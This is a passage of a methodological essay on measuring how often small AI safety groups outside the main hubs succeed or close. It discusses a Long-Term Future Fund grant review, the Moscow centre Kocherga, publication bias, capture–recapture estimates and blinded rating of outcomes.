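| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Suppose a grant counts as a success if it did as well as expected or better. Of the 17 grants with a visible result, 11 succeeded, or 65 percent. The other six had very little information. If all six failed, the success rate was 11 of 23, or 48 percent. If all six succeeded, it was 17 of 23, or 74 percent. The gap between these bounds is 26 percentage points, which equals the six grants' share of the total. Learning the outcome of one more grant would narrow it by about four points.

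Sempere also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. If we count those as unknown too, the bounds widen to 39 and 79 percent. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a small field, where the people best placed to judge a project often know whoever ran it.

Sempere put the success rate at "30 to 40%", below even the 48 percent, and didn't explain the calculation. Counting only the grants that did better than expected gives 6 of the 17 with a visible result, or 35 percent. Counting the 11 successes against all 28 grants, including the five that Sempere didn't evaluate, gives 39 percent. The 11 successes also received 41 percent of the money. Sempere could have meant any of these, and none conflicts with the table.

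It is also unclear whether 30 to 40 percent is a good success rate. Sempere found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader instead thought that so many successes meant the fund wasn't taking enough risk. This can't be settled from the categories, because they compare each grant with what someone expected of it. A long shot that did "as expected" may have achieved very little, and a grant that fell short of high expectations may have done more good than all the others.

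Even the number of grants is slightly uncertain. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) announcement lists four grantees and $95,500, and its *April 2019* (2019) announcement lists 21 grantees and $875,150. Together they list 25 grantees and $970,650, while Sempere counts 28 grants and $998,650. The $28,000 difference matches a grant that the fund recommended in April but a private donor paid for, so Sempere probably included it. That would explain the difference in money but only one of the three extra grants.

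These figures can't be used as a success rate for non-hub groups. Most of the April money went to individuals or to three American organizations: MIRI, Ought, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. The clearest non-hub projects were a research camp near Madrid, a two-day careers workshop organized from Zürich, and a community centre in Moscow. All the grantees had also won funding, which most small groups never do. The grants are also old. Commenters pointed out in 2021 that the fund had changed a good deal since 2018, and it is now closing.

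The method of calculating bounds can still be used for non-hub groups, but the bounds would probably be much wider. In the invented example of 50 groups, suppose a researcher learns the outcomes of all 20 survivors, 12 of which succeeded, and of five closed groups, one of which succeeded. The success rate among these 25 groups is 52 percent, but the true rate across all 50 could be anywhere from 26 to 76 percent.

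### Silent grantees and private verdicts

Sempere was surprised by how many grantees had little about them online, and at first assumed that their projects had failed. He followed up with some and learned that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to assess. So it would be too harsh to count all six grants with little online about them as failures, although having produced work doesn't mean that a project succeeded.

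A quick search may also favour people with a track record, because they tend to have a website and readers who link to them, which makes their successes easier to find. Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done similar work did much better than those who hadn't. That is plausible, but a quick search could exaggerate the difference.

Sempere wrote up each grant separately and shared the result with some of the fund's managers, but otherwise kept it private. In *Measure is unceasing* (2021), Sempere lists the options for publication: every verdict, all but the most embarrassing, only the good ones, two examples, or just the totals. Sempere chose two examples plus the totals, reasoning that people who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and that a public verdict could lead others to treat them poorly when most had probably taken a reasonable risk that didn't work out. The verdicts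 were also speculative, and a wrong one could greatly harm the person concerned.

Sempere published two examples. One was Robert Miles, the former RAISE lecturer, who was already a fairly public figure. The other was the founder of the Moscow centre, whom Sempere asked for permission. Sempere rated Miles's grant better than expected and the Moscow grant as expected. The review was meant to include failures, but it named only successes and gave only the number of unsuccessful grants, which was three.

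Totals are enough to estimate a success rate, but outsiders cannot use the three failures to learn what went wrong, point out a mistake in the verdicts, or check whether one of those projects later succeeded. Sempere acknowledged that publishing would have let readers correct errors, and wondered whether evaluators should let people respond before publication, which would take much more work. Some grantees may mind publication less than evaluators fear, since one replied that Sempere was welcome to publish their evaluation.

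### A verdict that went out of date

The Moscow centre, Kocherga, was mainly for people interested in rationality, the study of how to reason and decide better. It also attracted people interested in effective altruism and AI safety, some of whom hoped to move abroad and work for MIRI. It is debatable whether Kocherga was an AI safety group, but its history is unusually easy to follow.

Slava Matyukhin founded Kocherga and opened it in September 2015 in a four-room semi-basement. Visitors paid about four cents a minute, and the tea, biscuits and most events were free. According to Matyukhin's 2018 report, *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, Kocherga held 40 to 50 events a month, and more than 150 people had taken its paid courses. It was also losing $1,000 to $3,000 a month. Matyukhin had covered the losses from savings, which were nearly gone, and the landlord was trying to sell the premises.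 An observer that summer might well have expected Kocherga to close by the end of the year.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Kocherga $50,000 in 2019. In the announcement, the fund manager who recommended the grant called Kocherga financially self-sustaining. Matyukhin's application, however, asked for help with expenses until Kocherga became profitable, though its finances may have improved since the summer. The manager also acknowledged knowing of no major insights or unusually talented people from the Russian community, and thought the language barrier was probably a large part of the reason.

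By 2021 the prospects looked better. Matyukhin told Sempere that the grant had kept Kocherga going until 2020, and that it had then become financially independent. Kocherga had moved its events online during the pandemic and was holding 8 to 12 a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere found this hard to evaluate without knowing Russian, so he relied largely on Matyukhin's account. He judged that the grant had been as successful as expected.

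Kocherga has since closed. Several years after the 2018 report, somebody asked under it whether Kocherga was still active, and Matyukhin answered in a few sentences. The venue had shut during the pandemic, and online events had continued for about two years. After the war in Ukraine began, Matyukhin left Russia, and the project was mostly dead from then on. A few months before the reply, the organizers had closed the remaining chats and archived the website. Matyukhin sometimes thought of writing a post-mortem but doubted it would happen, so if nobody had asked, there might be no English account of how Kocherga ended.

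The 2021 verdict may have been right. If success meant keeping the centre going for two more years, Kocherga succeeded. But in its application Kocherga also promised a working model for building communities around the world, and the 2018 report described hopes for more centres in Russian cities and 300 to 500 students a year. There is no sign that Kocherga achieved any of this. Its end is weak evidence about whether a similar centre would last in Warsaw, since few groups have to survive both a pandemic and their founder's departure from a country at war.

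If we now counted Kocherga as a failure, the success rate among the 17 grants with a visible result would fall from 65 to 59 percent. But it would be unfair to revise only the grants whose projects have closed, because some of the others may have done better since 2021. Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and those made in the two years after it averaged 107,000. A researcher would have to reassess all the grants on the same date, or judge each one a fixed number of years after it began.

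### Why nobody writes the account

Matyukhin said he wrote the long 2018 report to ask for donations because Kocherga was running out of money. It included monthly spending on rent, cleaning and biscuits. Once a group has closed, it has nothing left to raise money for, and a report on why it closed would take just as long to write.

In a 2018 reply to readers, Matyukhin promised another post with more about the community, but warned that it might take a few weeks because writing in English was slow. By early 2019 Matyukhin had several long posts in mind that might improve Kocherga's reputation abroad, but thought they would take a lot of effort for an uncertain benefit. Kocherga was open and looking for grants at the time. An organizer in Jakarta or Sofia whose group has just closed has even less reason to explain the closure to strangers in a second language. An account may exist in the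 group's own language, where an English search won't find it.

Closing a group can also leave people too tired to write about it, and usually nobody is paid to write because the salaries have stopped. *Some ideas for improving or reducing the costs of failure transparency* suggests that funders could pay grantees extra to write up what they learned, whether or not the project succeeded. For example, if a donor gave 50 groups $100,000 each and promised each group another $1,000 for a final account, the accounts would add only 1 percent to the cost. The donor should probably promise the money at the start, since organizers are harder to find after they have moved on.

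Payment wouldn't remove the fear of looking bad. Hobbhahn (2022), in *EA needs to understand its “failures” better*, argues that people who fail at a project easily come to think of themselves as failures, and that those who do often leave the effective altruism community quietly. The people who stay then see mostly successes and overestimate their own chances. An organizer who wants to stay in the field also has reason to be careful because only a few funders support this work, and one of them might read a frank account of bad management, or of a funder's bad decision, when considering the organizer's next application.

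Funders could fill some of the gaps, but they publish little of what they know. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers behind the April 2019 grants, wrote that funders in effective altruism tend to give little feedback to the groups they support or turn down, usually for lack of time. Habryka tried to do better by publishing long explanations of why the fund had made particular grants. These are useful, but the managers wrote them before anyone knew how the projects would turn out. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had done a review like the one in 2021.

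### What happens to experiments that don't work

Nobody seems to have measured how much more often people in AI safety groups stay silent about failures than about successes, but there is a good study of social scientists.

Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the records of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers. Reviewers choose the best proposals, and a survey company carries them out on a representative sample of American adults. Because the programme keeps a list of every experiment it has run, Franco and colleagues could look for those that never led to a paper. They searched for papers from 249 experiments run between 2002 and 2012, and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they found none. They could use 221 of the experiments in their analysis. They called a result strong if the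 tests supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most were not supported, and mixed otherwise.

| Result | Never written up | Written but not published | Published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 31 | 56 | 91 |
| Mixed | 10 | 32 | 40 | 82 |
| Null | 31 | 7 | 10 | 48 |

Researchers never wrote up 65 percent of the experiments with null results, compared with 4 percent of those with strong results. Null results made up 22 percent of all the experiments but only 9 percent of those in published papers.

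Most null results disappeared because researchers decided not to write them up, rather than because journals rejected them. Once researchers had written a paper, they published it 64 percent of the time if the result was strong and 59 percent if it was null, a difference that could easily be chance.

Twenty-six of those authors explained their reasons in detail. Fifteen thought that nobody would publish a null result, even when they found it interesting themselves. Nine had made the experiment a lower priority and turned to other work. The other two had gone on to publish papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those papers would not have known that a better test had already produced a null result.

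Of the 45 experiments that nobody wrote up, 31 had null results, about three times the rate among all the experiments. The other 14 had mixed or strong results. If Sempere's six grants with no visible result followed the same pattern, and mixed results counted as success, about two of the six would have succeeded. That would put the success rate for all 23 grants at 57 percent, between the two bounds but below the 65 percent for grants with a visible result.

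That estimate is very rough, because academics and organizers have different reasons to write. A researcher with a strong result needs the paper for a job or promotion, so their silence is a bad sign. An organizer whose reading group went well gets very little from writing about it in English. I expect successful groups to be silent much more often than successful experimenters, which would make a group's silence weaker evidence of failure.

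The habit of not writing up null results can change. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who had applied to the same programme between October 2012 and January 2018, and got answers about 544 of 794 proposals. Researchers were still less likely to write up results that weren't statistically significant, but the difference was substantially smaller than in the earlier decade. In the published version, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, they note that the later period coincided with a movement for more open science, and suggest that researchers had come to see null results as more important. They also checked a small random sample of experiments whose researchers hadn't answered the survey and found the same pattern, which is some reassurance that nonresponse didn't skew the findings.

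A survey of applicants to a grant programme found that researchers had still pursued 324 of the 437 rejected proposals (74 percent). An experiment is easier to continue without a grant than an organization with salaries to pay, but a funder's rejection doesn't prove that an AI safety group closed.

### Which failures people talk about

Some people publish accounts of their failures, but these are probably a biased sample of all failures.

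Many of the people who talk about failing have since succeeded. *On being ambitious* gives a first-hand account of a few evenings where entrepreneurs described their failures. Every speaker had gone on to do great things, and nobody spoke about a third failed attempt or the breakdown and money troubles that came after it.

In *What are some high-EV but failed EA projects?*, Dickens (2022) asked for examples of promising projects that had failed. A founder of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, replied that few people knew about the founders' first attempt at something similar, in 2016. They had failed to get lasting funding and given up for more than a year before trying again in 2018. Another reply described how Wave, a mobile money company, had failed in Ethiopia before it succeeded in Senegal. If the later attempts had also failed, we might never have heard of the earlier ones.

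This can also distort the lessons. The Rethink Priorities founder said the second attempt went better because the team had more of a track record and funded itself for six months before asking for money, and because funders had more to give. The advice to work unpaid for six months comes from people for whom it worked. Others may have spent their savings the same way without getting a grant, and they would have had less reason to answer Dickens.

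Failures are also easier to hear about when a larger organization survives to report them. When someone asked for examples in *Failed EA orgs?*, a reply named three projects that had shut down, none of them AI safety groups. Two had come from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, and the third was a programme of the charity Evidence Action. But larger organizations don't always report failures. GoodAI seems never to have announced the end of its safety team.

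Organizers may find some causes of failure more comfortable to write about than others. Matyukhin's 2018 report included a detailed budget but only two sentences on the "drama" of late 2014, when key members left and the group's first attempt at a workshop collapsed. That restraint was probably kind to the people involved, but if most organizers show it, published accounts will mention money far more often than quarrels, and groups whose members just lost interest may leave no account at all.

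Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 30 closed groups ran out of money, and the other 20 closed because the organizers fell out or lost interest. Half of the groups that ran out of money publish an account, but only one of the other 20 does. Five of the six published accounts would then give lack of money as the cause, though it caused only a third of the closures. RAISE, AI Safety Support, Arkose and the Center for AI Policy all gave lack of money as at least part of the reason they closed. That may be typical of the field, which has few funders, but four published accounts aren't enough to show it.

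Post-mortems are still worth reading because each one describes a way that a group can fail, but a founder can't learn from them how common that failure is. Hobbhahn proposed that somebody track this in a spreadsheet of attempted projects, recording which ones failed, at what point and why, with a private version for people who don't want their failure made public. Hobbhahn thought such a list might already exist in private, but didn't know whom to ask.

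## Listing every group that started

A spreadsheet like the one Hobbhahn proposed would be most useful if its compiler entered each project before knowing how it turned out. Medical researchers do this when they assemble an inception cohort, which is all the patients whose illness began in a given period, identified at the start and followed from there. Here, the cohort would be all the AI safety groups outside the main hubs that started in a given period.

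Nobody seems to have listed every AI safety group that started outside the main hubs, though researchers have done something close to it for much larger organizations. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra et al., 2023) cites a widely used dataset of 534 international organizations that governments have created since 1815, of which 200 have ended. Governments usually sign a treaty when they found an organization, so researchers can find a record of the organization long after it dissolves. To find a course that three volunteers ran in Sofia, someone has to look in several places, preferably in a fixed order.

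### Fixing the rules before looking at names

The researcher first chooses a period, a set of places, and a definition of what counts as a group. For example, the study might cover continental Europe and Asia from January 2022 to December 2024. This period is recent enough for many web pages to survive and long enough ago for most of the groups to have achieved something or stopped.

A workable definition of a group might require at least two people, a name, and one dated activity meant to reduce harm from advanced AI, such as a course session or a policy paper. This would exclude a website somebody put up in a weekend but include volunteer groups that never had a bank account. People who applied for a grant and then did nothing could go on a separate list of plans, because a donor may also want to know how often a plan leads to a first meeting. The rules also need to cover safety teams inside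 companies and programmes inside think tanks. If two people apply the rules to the same dozen test cases and disagree about several, the rules are too vague.

All of this has to happen before anyone looks up outcomes. Someone who knows that a reading group in Lisbon stopped after four meetings can easily decide that it was never really a group. If it had won a grant after the fourth meeting, the same person would probably have counted it.

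### Old directories

Next, the researcher collects lists that people made during the period. Each can serve as a sampling frame, the list from which a study draws its subjects. None will be complete, so it helps to know what each is likely to miss.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which studies threats to human civilization, published one of the earliest directories. GCRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced the directory, which described 117 organizations. Seven months later, GCRI's *Organization Directory Updates* listed 15 additions and a new total of 130. Adding 15 to 117 gives 132, so two of the original entries had apparently been removed, but the update doesn't name them. Most of the additions worked on nuclear weapons or disease, and only one description, that of the Center for Policy on Emerging Technologies, mentions AI.

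*Organisations working on multiple global catastrophic risks* (Armstrong, 2014) lists 19 organizations, including the Brookings Institution and the World Economic Forum. It includes only organizations that worked on more than one such risk, so it leaves out any group that worked only on AI. Armstrong found the names through prior knowledge, Google searches and links on related websites, a method that favours organizations that are already well known.

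Turchin's *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources* reports that many links in the GCRI directory no longer worked a few years later. A dead link gives a researcher the name of a group that may have closed, which a directory of surviving groups would not, though the group may only have changed its web address. Turchin's map was meant to cover only active organizations, so it would have left out any that had closed by then. It included the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk.

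Turchin also noticed that small organizations concentrated on working with large ones and tended to ignore each other. If that is still true, a researcher who follows links from small groups won't find many new names and will keep ending up at the same few institutions in Berkeley and Oxford.

These three lists are too early for a cohort that starts in 2022, and they contain too few non-hub AI groups to make a cohort of their own. In October 2017, Issa Rice began work on AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in AI safety. Rice keeps the data in a public GitHub repository, which stores earlier versions, so a researcher should be able to see what the database contained on a given date. The database also records when people started and left their jobs. If everyone at a group left in the same month, the group probably closed. But Rice says that many of these dates are missing, along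 with many interns and former staff.

For the years since 2023, archived copies of the AISafety.com map and its predecessor would be more useful. If a group appears in a March copy but not the following September's, it closed, moved or was dropped from the map between those dates. The map's rules still exclude groups that stopped before producing anything, and web archives save pages irregularly, so some short-lived groups will appear in no copy.

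Language makes groups outside the hubs harder to list than groups in London or Washington. *Artificial Intelligence, the Consolidation of Power, and (Resisting) the Political Order* describes the RhetAI Coalition's 2025 list of 53 AI organizations, which could be from any country but had to have a website in English. Stanford PACS's *AI Civil Society Database*, which researchers compiled mostly between July and November 2023, has a column explaining how they handled websites in other languages and groups in China and Russia. The database covers a much wider field than AI safety, including work on "responsible" and "ethical" AI. Its compilers keep changing it, so a researcher should save a dated copy. To find the groups missing from these sources, someone who reads the local language will have to search old event pages and lists of university clubs in each country.

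### Registers, training programmes and events

Official registers differ between countries. In France, an association must declare itself to gain legal status, and the government publishes its name and purpose. A researcher can search these entries for mentions of AI and find associations unknown to English speakers. In Switzerland, an association can exist legally without registering. Japan's tax agency publishes the name and address of every registered corporation but not its purpose, so its list is useful only for checking groups the researcher already knows about.

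No register includes a group that never became a legal entity, and groups have less reason to become one if they can get funding without doing so. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026), a call for applications to a $1 million grant round, says applicants don't need a legal entity. Registers can also miss closures, as the IRS did with small nonprofits.

Training programmes and incubators have lists of their participants from before any of them starts a group. An organizer can ask everyone on the list whether they later tried to start one, and so learn even of attempts that lasted only a month. For example, asking everyone who attended Condor Camp's 2024 camp in South Africa would turn up the groups that six of them started at two universities there. But these programmes choose promising people and give them contacts, so their participants' groups will probably do better than groups whose founders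 had no such help.

Event programmes often print each speaker's affiliation, so they can record even a group that closed soon afterwards. GCRI once published a directory of 66 conferences on six continents, but small local meetings are more likely to include new groups. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a Long-Term Future Fund grant of $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan with about 40 people. A list of grants would show this under Conjecture, the London company that applied for it. The workshop's guest list would be more useful for finding people working in Japan, although most of the Japanese guests were senior researchers at established institutions, and an organizer of a student reading group might not have been invited.

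### Grants and the applicants who got nothing

Grant databases are probably the easiest source to use. *Announcing Trace* introduces a free one with more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003. Grants usually have a date and a purpose written before the outcome was known. The source list on Manifund's *Trace* includes an archived copy of the FTX Future Fund's website, so a researcher can still look up groups the fund supported before it collapsed. AI assigned most of the subject labels, and some of the amounts are estimates, so the researcher should check each recipient before adding it to the cohort.

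Funders' explanations of their grants sometimes mention groups that received no grant of their own. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Orpheus Lummis $10,000 to study AI safety, and its explanation quotes a plan to take part in David Krueger's reading group at Mila, in Montreal. A search for grants to reading groups would have missed the group.

But nearly all the entries in these databases record money that funders gave. Between January 2022 and April 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund paid out 327 grants and accepted 37.4 percent of applications, counting those it rejected without a full review. That implies about 550 refusals, none of which appear in the list of grants. The fund was also asked by 52 grantees not to publish reports on their grants.

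Grants from the fund also became harder to get during those months. Bergal and colleagues estimate that the stricter standard the fund adopted at the end of 2022 would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants it made earlier that year. A group that started in 2023 was therefore less likely to get onto the list than an equally good one that started a year earlier. Applications rose from 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023, but someone counting only new grantees might think that fewer groups were starting.

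Leaving out refused applicants can greatly change a success rate. Suppose 100 new groups apply to a fund and it supports 37. Twenty of those 37 succeed, as do 10 of the 63 it refuses. The success rate is 54 percent using the grant list and 30 percent using the application records. The gap doesn't show how well the fund chose, because the money may have helped the 37 succeed.

Application records would not cover everyone either. Some volunteer groups never ask for money, and some funders don't rely on applications. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, usually finds projects through its own research, according to Manifund (2026), so it has no list of every group it might have supported. By contrast, the Alignment Project, which funds alignment research, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries in its first round. UK AISI, the British institute that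 announced the results, shortlisted 101 and named 60 grantees. Most of the applicants probably came from existing universities and companies, but even a few dozen new groups among the 740 or so unsuccessful applications would be a large addition to a cohort.

Matt Brooks and colleagues promise in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that their new platform will publish all applications, reviews and funding decisions from its first round. A group in Jakarta that asked for $20,000 and got nothing, for example, would then leave a dated record of its plans. But some people won't apply if a rejection would be public, and they may well be those least sure of themselves.

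The records of the Long-Term Future Fund are worth saving soon, because its closure was announced on 11 August 2026 (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). By then it had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million (Lundin, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). If it had accepted 37.4 percent of applications throughout, it would have received about 2,200 and refused nearly 1,400. Many applications came from individuals and many from the hubs, but few other archives are likely to contain as many early attempts.

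It is unclear where all those records will end up. With applicants' permission, the Long-Term Future Fund has copied applications into Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share the cost of grants. The fund's managers write in one place that this covers almost all applications and in another that it covers live ones, so the old rejected applications may not have been copied. Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round of grants and published a report on what it funded.

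### Merging names and recording when each group began

After combining the lists, the researcher has to work out which entries refer to the same group, because names change and people misspell them. Readers of Turchin's map corrected "Leveraged Research" to Leverage Research, and pointed out that the Global Priorities Project had merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism. Impact Academy, which Lundin co-founded, is now called SteadRise. A researcher who didn't know this could record it as one group that closed and another that started. Groups in Asia may also appear once in the local script and once or twice in different English spellings.

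The Yearbook of International Organizations has dealt with this problem for decades. Its publisher, the Union of International Associations (UIA), gives each organization a number that stays the same across editions, according to UIA's *Continuity Between Editions*. The Yearbook also keeps entries for inactive and dissolved organizations, according to UIA's *Yearbook of International Organizations Online User Guide*. A University of Notre Dame library description, *Yearbook of international organizations*, lists the totals as over 37,500 active organizations and about 38,000 dormant ones, so removing the dormant entries would cut the directory by about half. The Yearbook won't contain many volunteer AI safety groups, but a cohort could use the same methods by giving each group a permanent number and never deleting a row.

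The researcher then records the earliest dated evidence that each group was active, such as an event page, a forum post or an archived website. The date the group first appeared in a list goes in a separate column. Correcting for left truncation, the loss of groups that folded before anyone listed them, requires both dates.

The researcher should save a dated copy of the cohort, and preferably publish it, before looking up what happened to the groups, so that nobody can quietly drop an awkward case. More names will come up during interviews, for example when a founder in Prague remembers a rival that closed. The researcher should record these on a separate list, because the way people remember a group depends on how it ended.

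### Estimating how many groups appear on no list

Some groups will be missing from every source. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch more and count how many have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with lists.

Suppose an archived map contains 40 groups from the period and a fund's application records contain 30, with 12 groups on both. (These numbers are invented.) Together the lists name 58 different groups. The map includes 12 of the 30 applicants, or 40 percent. If it also includes 40 percent of all the groups that started, there must have been 100, since 40 is 40 percent of 100. For lists of size a and b that share m names, the estimate is:

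N = (a × b) / m = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

This formula tends to give slightly high answers when the lists are short. Chapman's correction adjusts for that:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (41 × 31) / 13 − 1 ≈ 97

About 40 groups, then, started without getting onto either list. This estimate depends heavily on how many groups appear on both lists. If the researcher had failed to match two of the 12 shared groups because their names had changed, the simple estimate of the total would rise from 100 to 120.

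The method also assumes that a group on one list is no more likely than any other group to be on the other. This is rarely true of AI safety groups, because a well-known group with a good English website is more likely both to get onto a map and to hear about a grant. In the next example, the lists are the same size as before, but 170 groups really started.

| | All groups | On the map | Applied for a grant | On both lists |
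|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an English website | 20 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Without an English website | 150 | 25 | 18 | 3 |
| Total | 170 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The researcher sees only the last three columns. The totals still give an estimate of 100, which is 70 too low, because most of the shared names come from the same 20 groups with English websites. This overlap makes the map look much more complete than it is.

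Estimating the two kinds of group separately fixes this. The formula gives (15 × 12) / 9 = 20 groups with English websites and (25 × 18) / 3 = 150 without, which add up to the correct 170. But the second figure depends on only three shared names. If there had been two or four by chance, the estimate would have been 225 or about 113.

A third list can reveal the problem even when the researcher doesn't know what the first two have in common. For example, event programmes might list 34 of the 170 groups, and be equally likely to include a group whether or not it has an English website. They share 8 names with the map and 6 with the grant applications. Pairing the programmes with the map gives (40 × 34) / 8 = 170 groups, and pairing them with the applications gives (30 × 34) / 6 = 170. Pairing the map with the applications still gives 100, so at least one of the pairs must be giving a wrong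 estimate.

The researcher can't assume the highest figure is correct. If the third list mainly contained groups that the other two tended to miss, it would share few names with them and make the estimate too high. A list of French groups and a list of Japanese groups might share no names, in which case the simple formula has no answer. Three lists can also produce similar estimates that are all wrong, if each list is more likely to include the same well-known groups.

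With three lists, a group can appear on one, two or all three, which makes seven combinations. Statisticians can model the seven counts while allowing for some lists being related to others, but they still have to make an assumption about the eighth combination, the unobserved groups on no list. Two friends in Tallinn who met twice and told nobody had no chance of being listed, and no statistical method can recover groups like theirs from the lists. When most of the lists come from English-language directories and funders, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

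Capture–recapture also estimates only the number of missing groups, not what they achieved. If 20 of the 58 groups on the first two lists had succeeded, the success rate among them would be 34 percent. If there were 100 groups in total, the true rate could be from 20 to 62 percent. It would probably be nearer 20, since successful groups are more likely to be noticed.

### What a funder could record from the first grant

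A funder could avoid most of this investigation by keeping the right records from the start. The new Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds announced the same day it announced the older fund's closure, is well placed to do so. Lundin, who runs it, describes its funding as early-stage, fast and "tolerant of failure", and expects most grants to produce little or nothing, with an occasional very large success making up for the rest. Grants will typically be below $150,000. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for only about 23 grants at the old fund's average of roughly $43,000, so keeping good records on all of them would not take long.

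A funder can tolerate failure without recording it. Lundin plans to list public grants in a database and publish quarterly reports, with totals by subject and grant size, an assessment of impact, and some representative explanations of what the fund supported and why. The first report is due before the end of 2026. These plans don't mention refused applicants or a later check on whether each group still exists, so a founder in Warsaw could read every report without learning how many similar founders had applied.

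The fund could get most of what a later study needs by adding a few questions to its application form and keeping the answers from everyone, including those it refuses:

- the group's name, any earlier names, and a permanent number
- the city where it has its main base, and the date of its first activity
- how many people work on it, and how many of them it pays
- what the applicants would count as success, and by when
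- the amount they asked for, the decision, and its date
- two people to contact later, with addresses that don't depend on the group's own website
- whether a researcher may contact them and use their answers

The fund could email every applicant once a year to ask whether their group is still active. Refused applicants would have less reason to reply, but many would still have something to report, since three quarters of the researchers whose survey proposals the American programme rejected went ahead anyway.

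Other funders could begin with applications they already have. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million for proposals on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, so nobody knows yet how the projects will turn out. Many of the applicants are probably outside the main hubs, although Britain, which has a main hub, is a middle power too. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, so a donor would learn very little about reading groups from this cohort.

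Privacy limits what funders can share. The Transformative AI Fund will include private grants only in its totals. AI Watch generally removes information about a person if there is a good reason to keep it private and it isn't easy to find elsewhere. In the EU, data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and a note that a two-person group failed is information about both of its members. Removing the group's name may not be enough, because people in the field will recognize the only AI safety group in a small country. Applicants who let a fund share their proposal with other funders have not necessarily agreed to let a researcher study it.

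It is best for a fund to ask for permission on the application form. If it waits until the groups have finished, those that went badly will probably refuse more often, and the study will again contain too many successes.

A fund can help with old applications without naming any applicants. It could publish how many applications it received and accepted from each region each year. It could also privately compare a researcher's list of 40 groups with its own 30 applicants and report only that 12 names match. From these three numbers, the researcher could estimate that about 100 groups started.

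## Following the groups and comparing them with the hubs

After listing the groups that started, a researcher has to find out what became of each one. Spending more time on the famous groups, because every search for them turns up something, would distort the results. Suppose half of the famous groups and half of the obscure ones succeeded, and that a day's search finds every success while an hour's search finds only half of them. A researcher who spends a day on each famous group and an hour on each obscure one will report success rates of 50 percent for the famous groups and 25 percent for the obscure ones.

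To prevent this, the researcher can write down the steps in advance and take all of them for every group. The steps might be to look the group up in the official register, read archived copies of its website, search for it in the local language, and email two former members and one funder, with two reminders each. If these steps don't establish what happened to the group, the researcher records the outcome as unknown.

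Registers can give the wrong date or the wrong outcome. Charizone's *What do charity closures actually look like?* (2026) warns that a removal date on the Charity Commission's register is the date the register was updated, not necessarily the date the charity stopped working. By its count, 16 percent of removals were re-registrations. Companies House, the British register of companies, lists some charities under a single status, "Converted / Closed", so a researcher has to check the Charity Commission's entry to learn whether the charity converted or closed.

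Former members and funders usually know more, but some groups have many more such contacts than others. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* reports that one person held senior positions at four organizations and had funded many groups in the field. Someone like that could settle several cases in one phone call, while following up on a volunteer course in Manila that never had a donor may take a week of emails.

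Asking is also worthwhile even when a group has already published an account. The Center for Effective Aid Policy, which lobbied European governments to spend foreign aid more cost-effectively, closed in May 2024. Its director wrote a long public post-mortem and mentioned private write-ups of the policies the group had tried to promote. The director was reluctant to name one cause of the closure. The field was crowded, the briefing papers weren't good enough, neither founder had worked in development, and the director had lost motivation. A form with space for only one reason for closure would have left out most of this.

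### Rating success without knowing who survived

A rater who knows that a group closed may judge its earlier work more harshly. To avoid this, an assistant can prepare a file on each group's first three years that leaves out its name, its present status and anything that happened later. Two raters then decide separately whether the group met the success criterion, and a third settles disagreements.

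Nobody seems to have tested this on AI safety groups, but medical researchers have studied the same problem in trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* pooled 12 studies covering 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Trials seemed to overstate a treatment's benefits when the people assessing patients knew who had received it, although the reviewers had low certainty in this finding. They were more confident in three studies that compared blinded and unblinded assessments within the same trials, whose results were in the same direction.

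How much blinding matters depends on what the assessor has to judge. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found almost no effect when it combined objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes alone, trials without blinding gave odds ratios about 36 percent more favourable to the treatment. Earlier reviews cited in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* found exaggeration of 27 to 68 percent, depending on the type of outcome.

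A researcher with little money should blind the judgement calls, such as whether a briefing influenced officials, and worry less about facts an employer can confirm, such as whether someone got a job. Blinding will fail for groups that every rater recognizes. To check for this, the researcher can ask raters to guess, after each file, whether the group still exists. If they are right much more often than they would be by chance, the blinding has failed, and raters from another field would be better.

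The criterion for success has to come first in any case. Ought, whose staff mostly moved to Elicit, shows how much two informed people can disagree without one. The contractor wondered how donors felt about having paid for research that a for-profit company was built on. A commenter who is friends with Elicit's founders replied that Ought had spent about $10 million over its lifetime and got about $8 million back by selling its Elicit shares, money it could now give to other projects. Ought fails if success means still doing alignment research but does rather well if it means good value for the donors' money, so two raters using these different criteria would disagree about it even if they had identical files.

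### Estimating survival when some groups are out of sight

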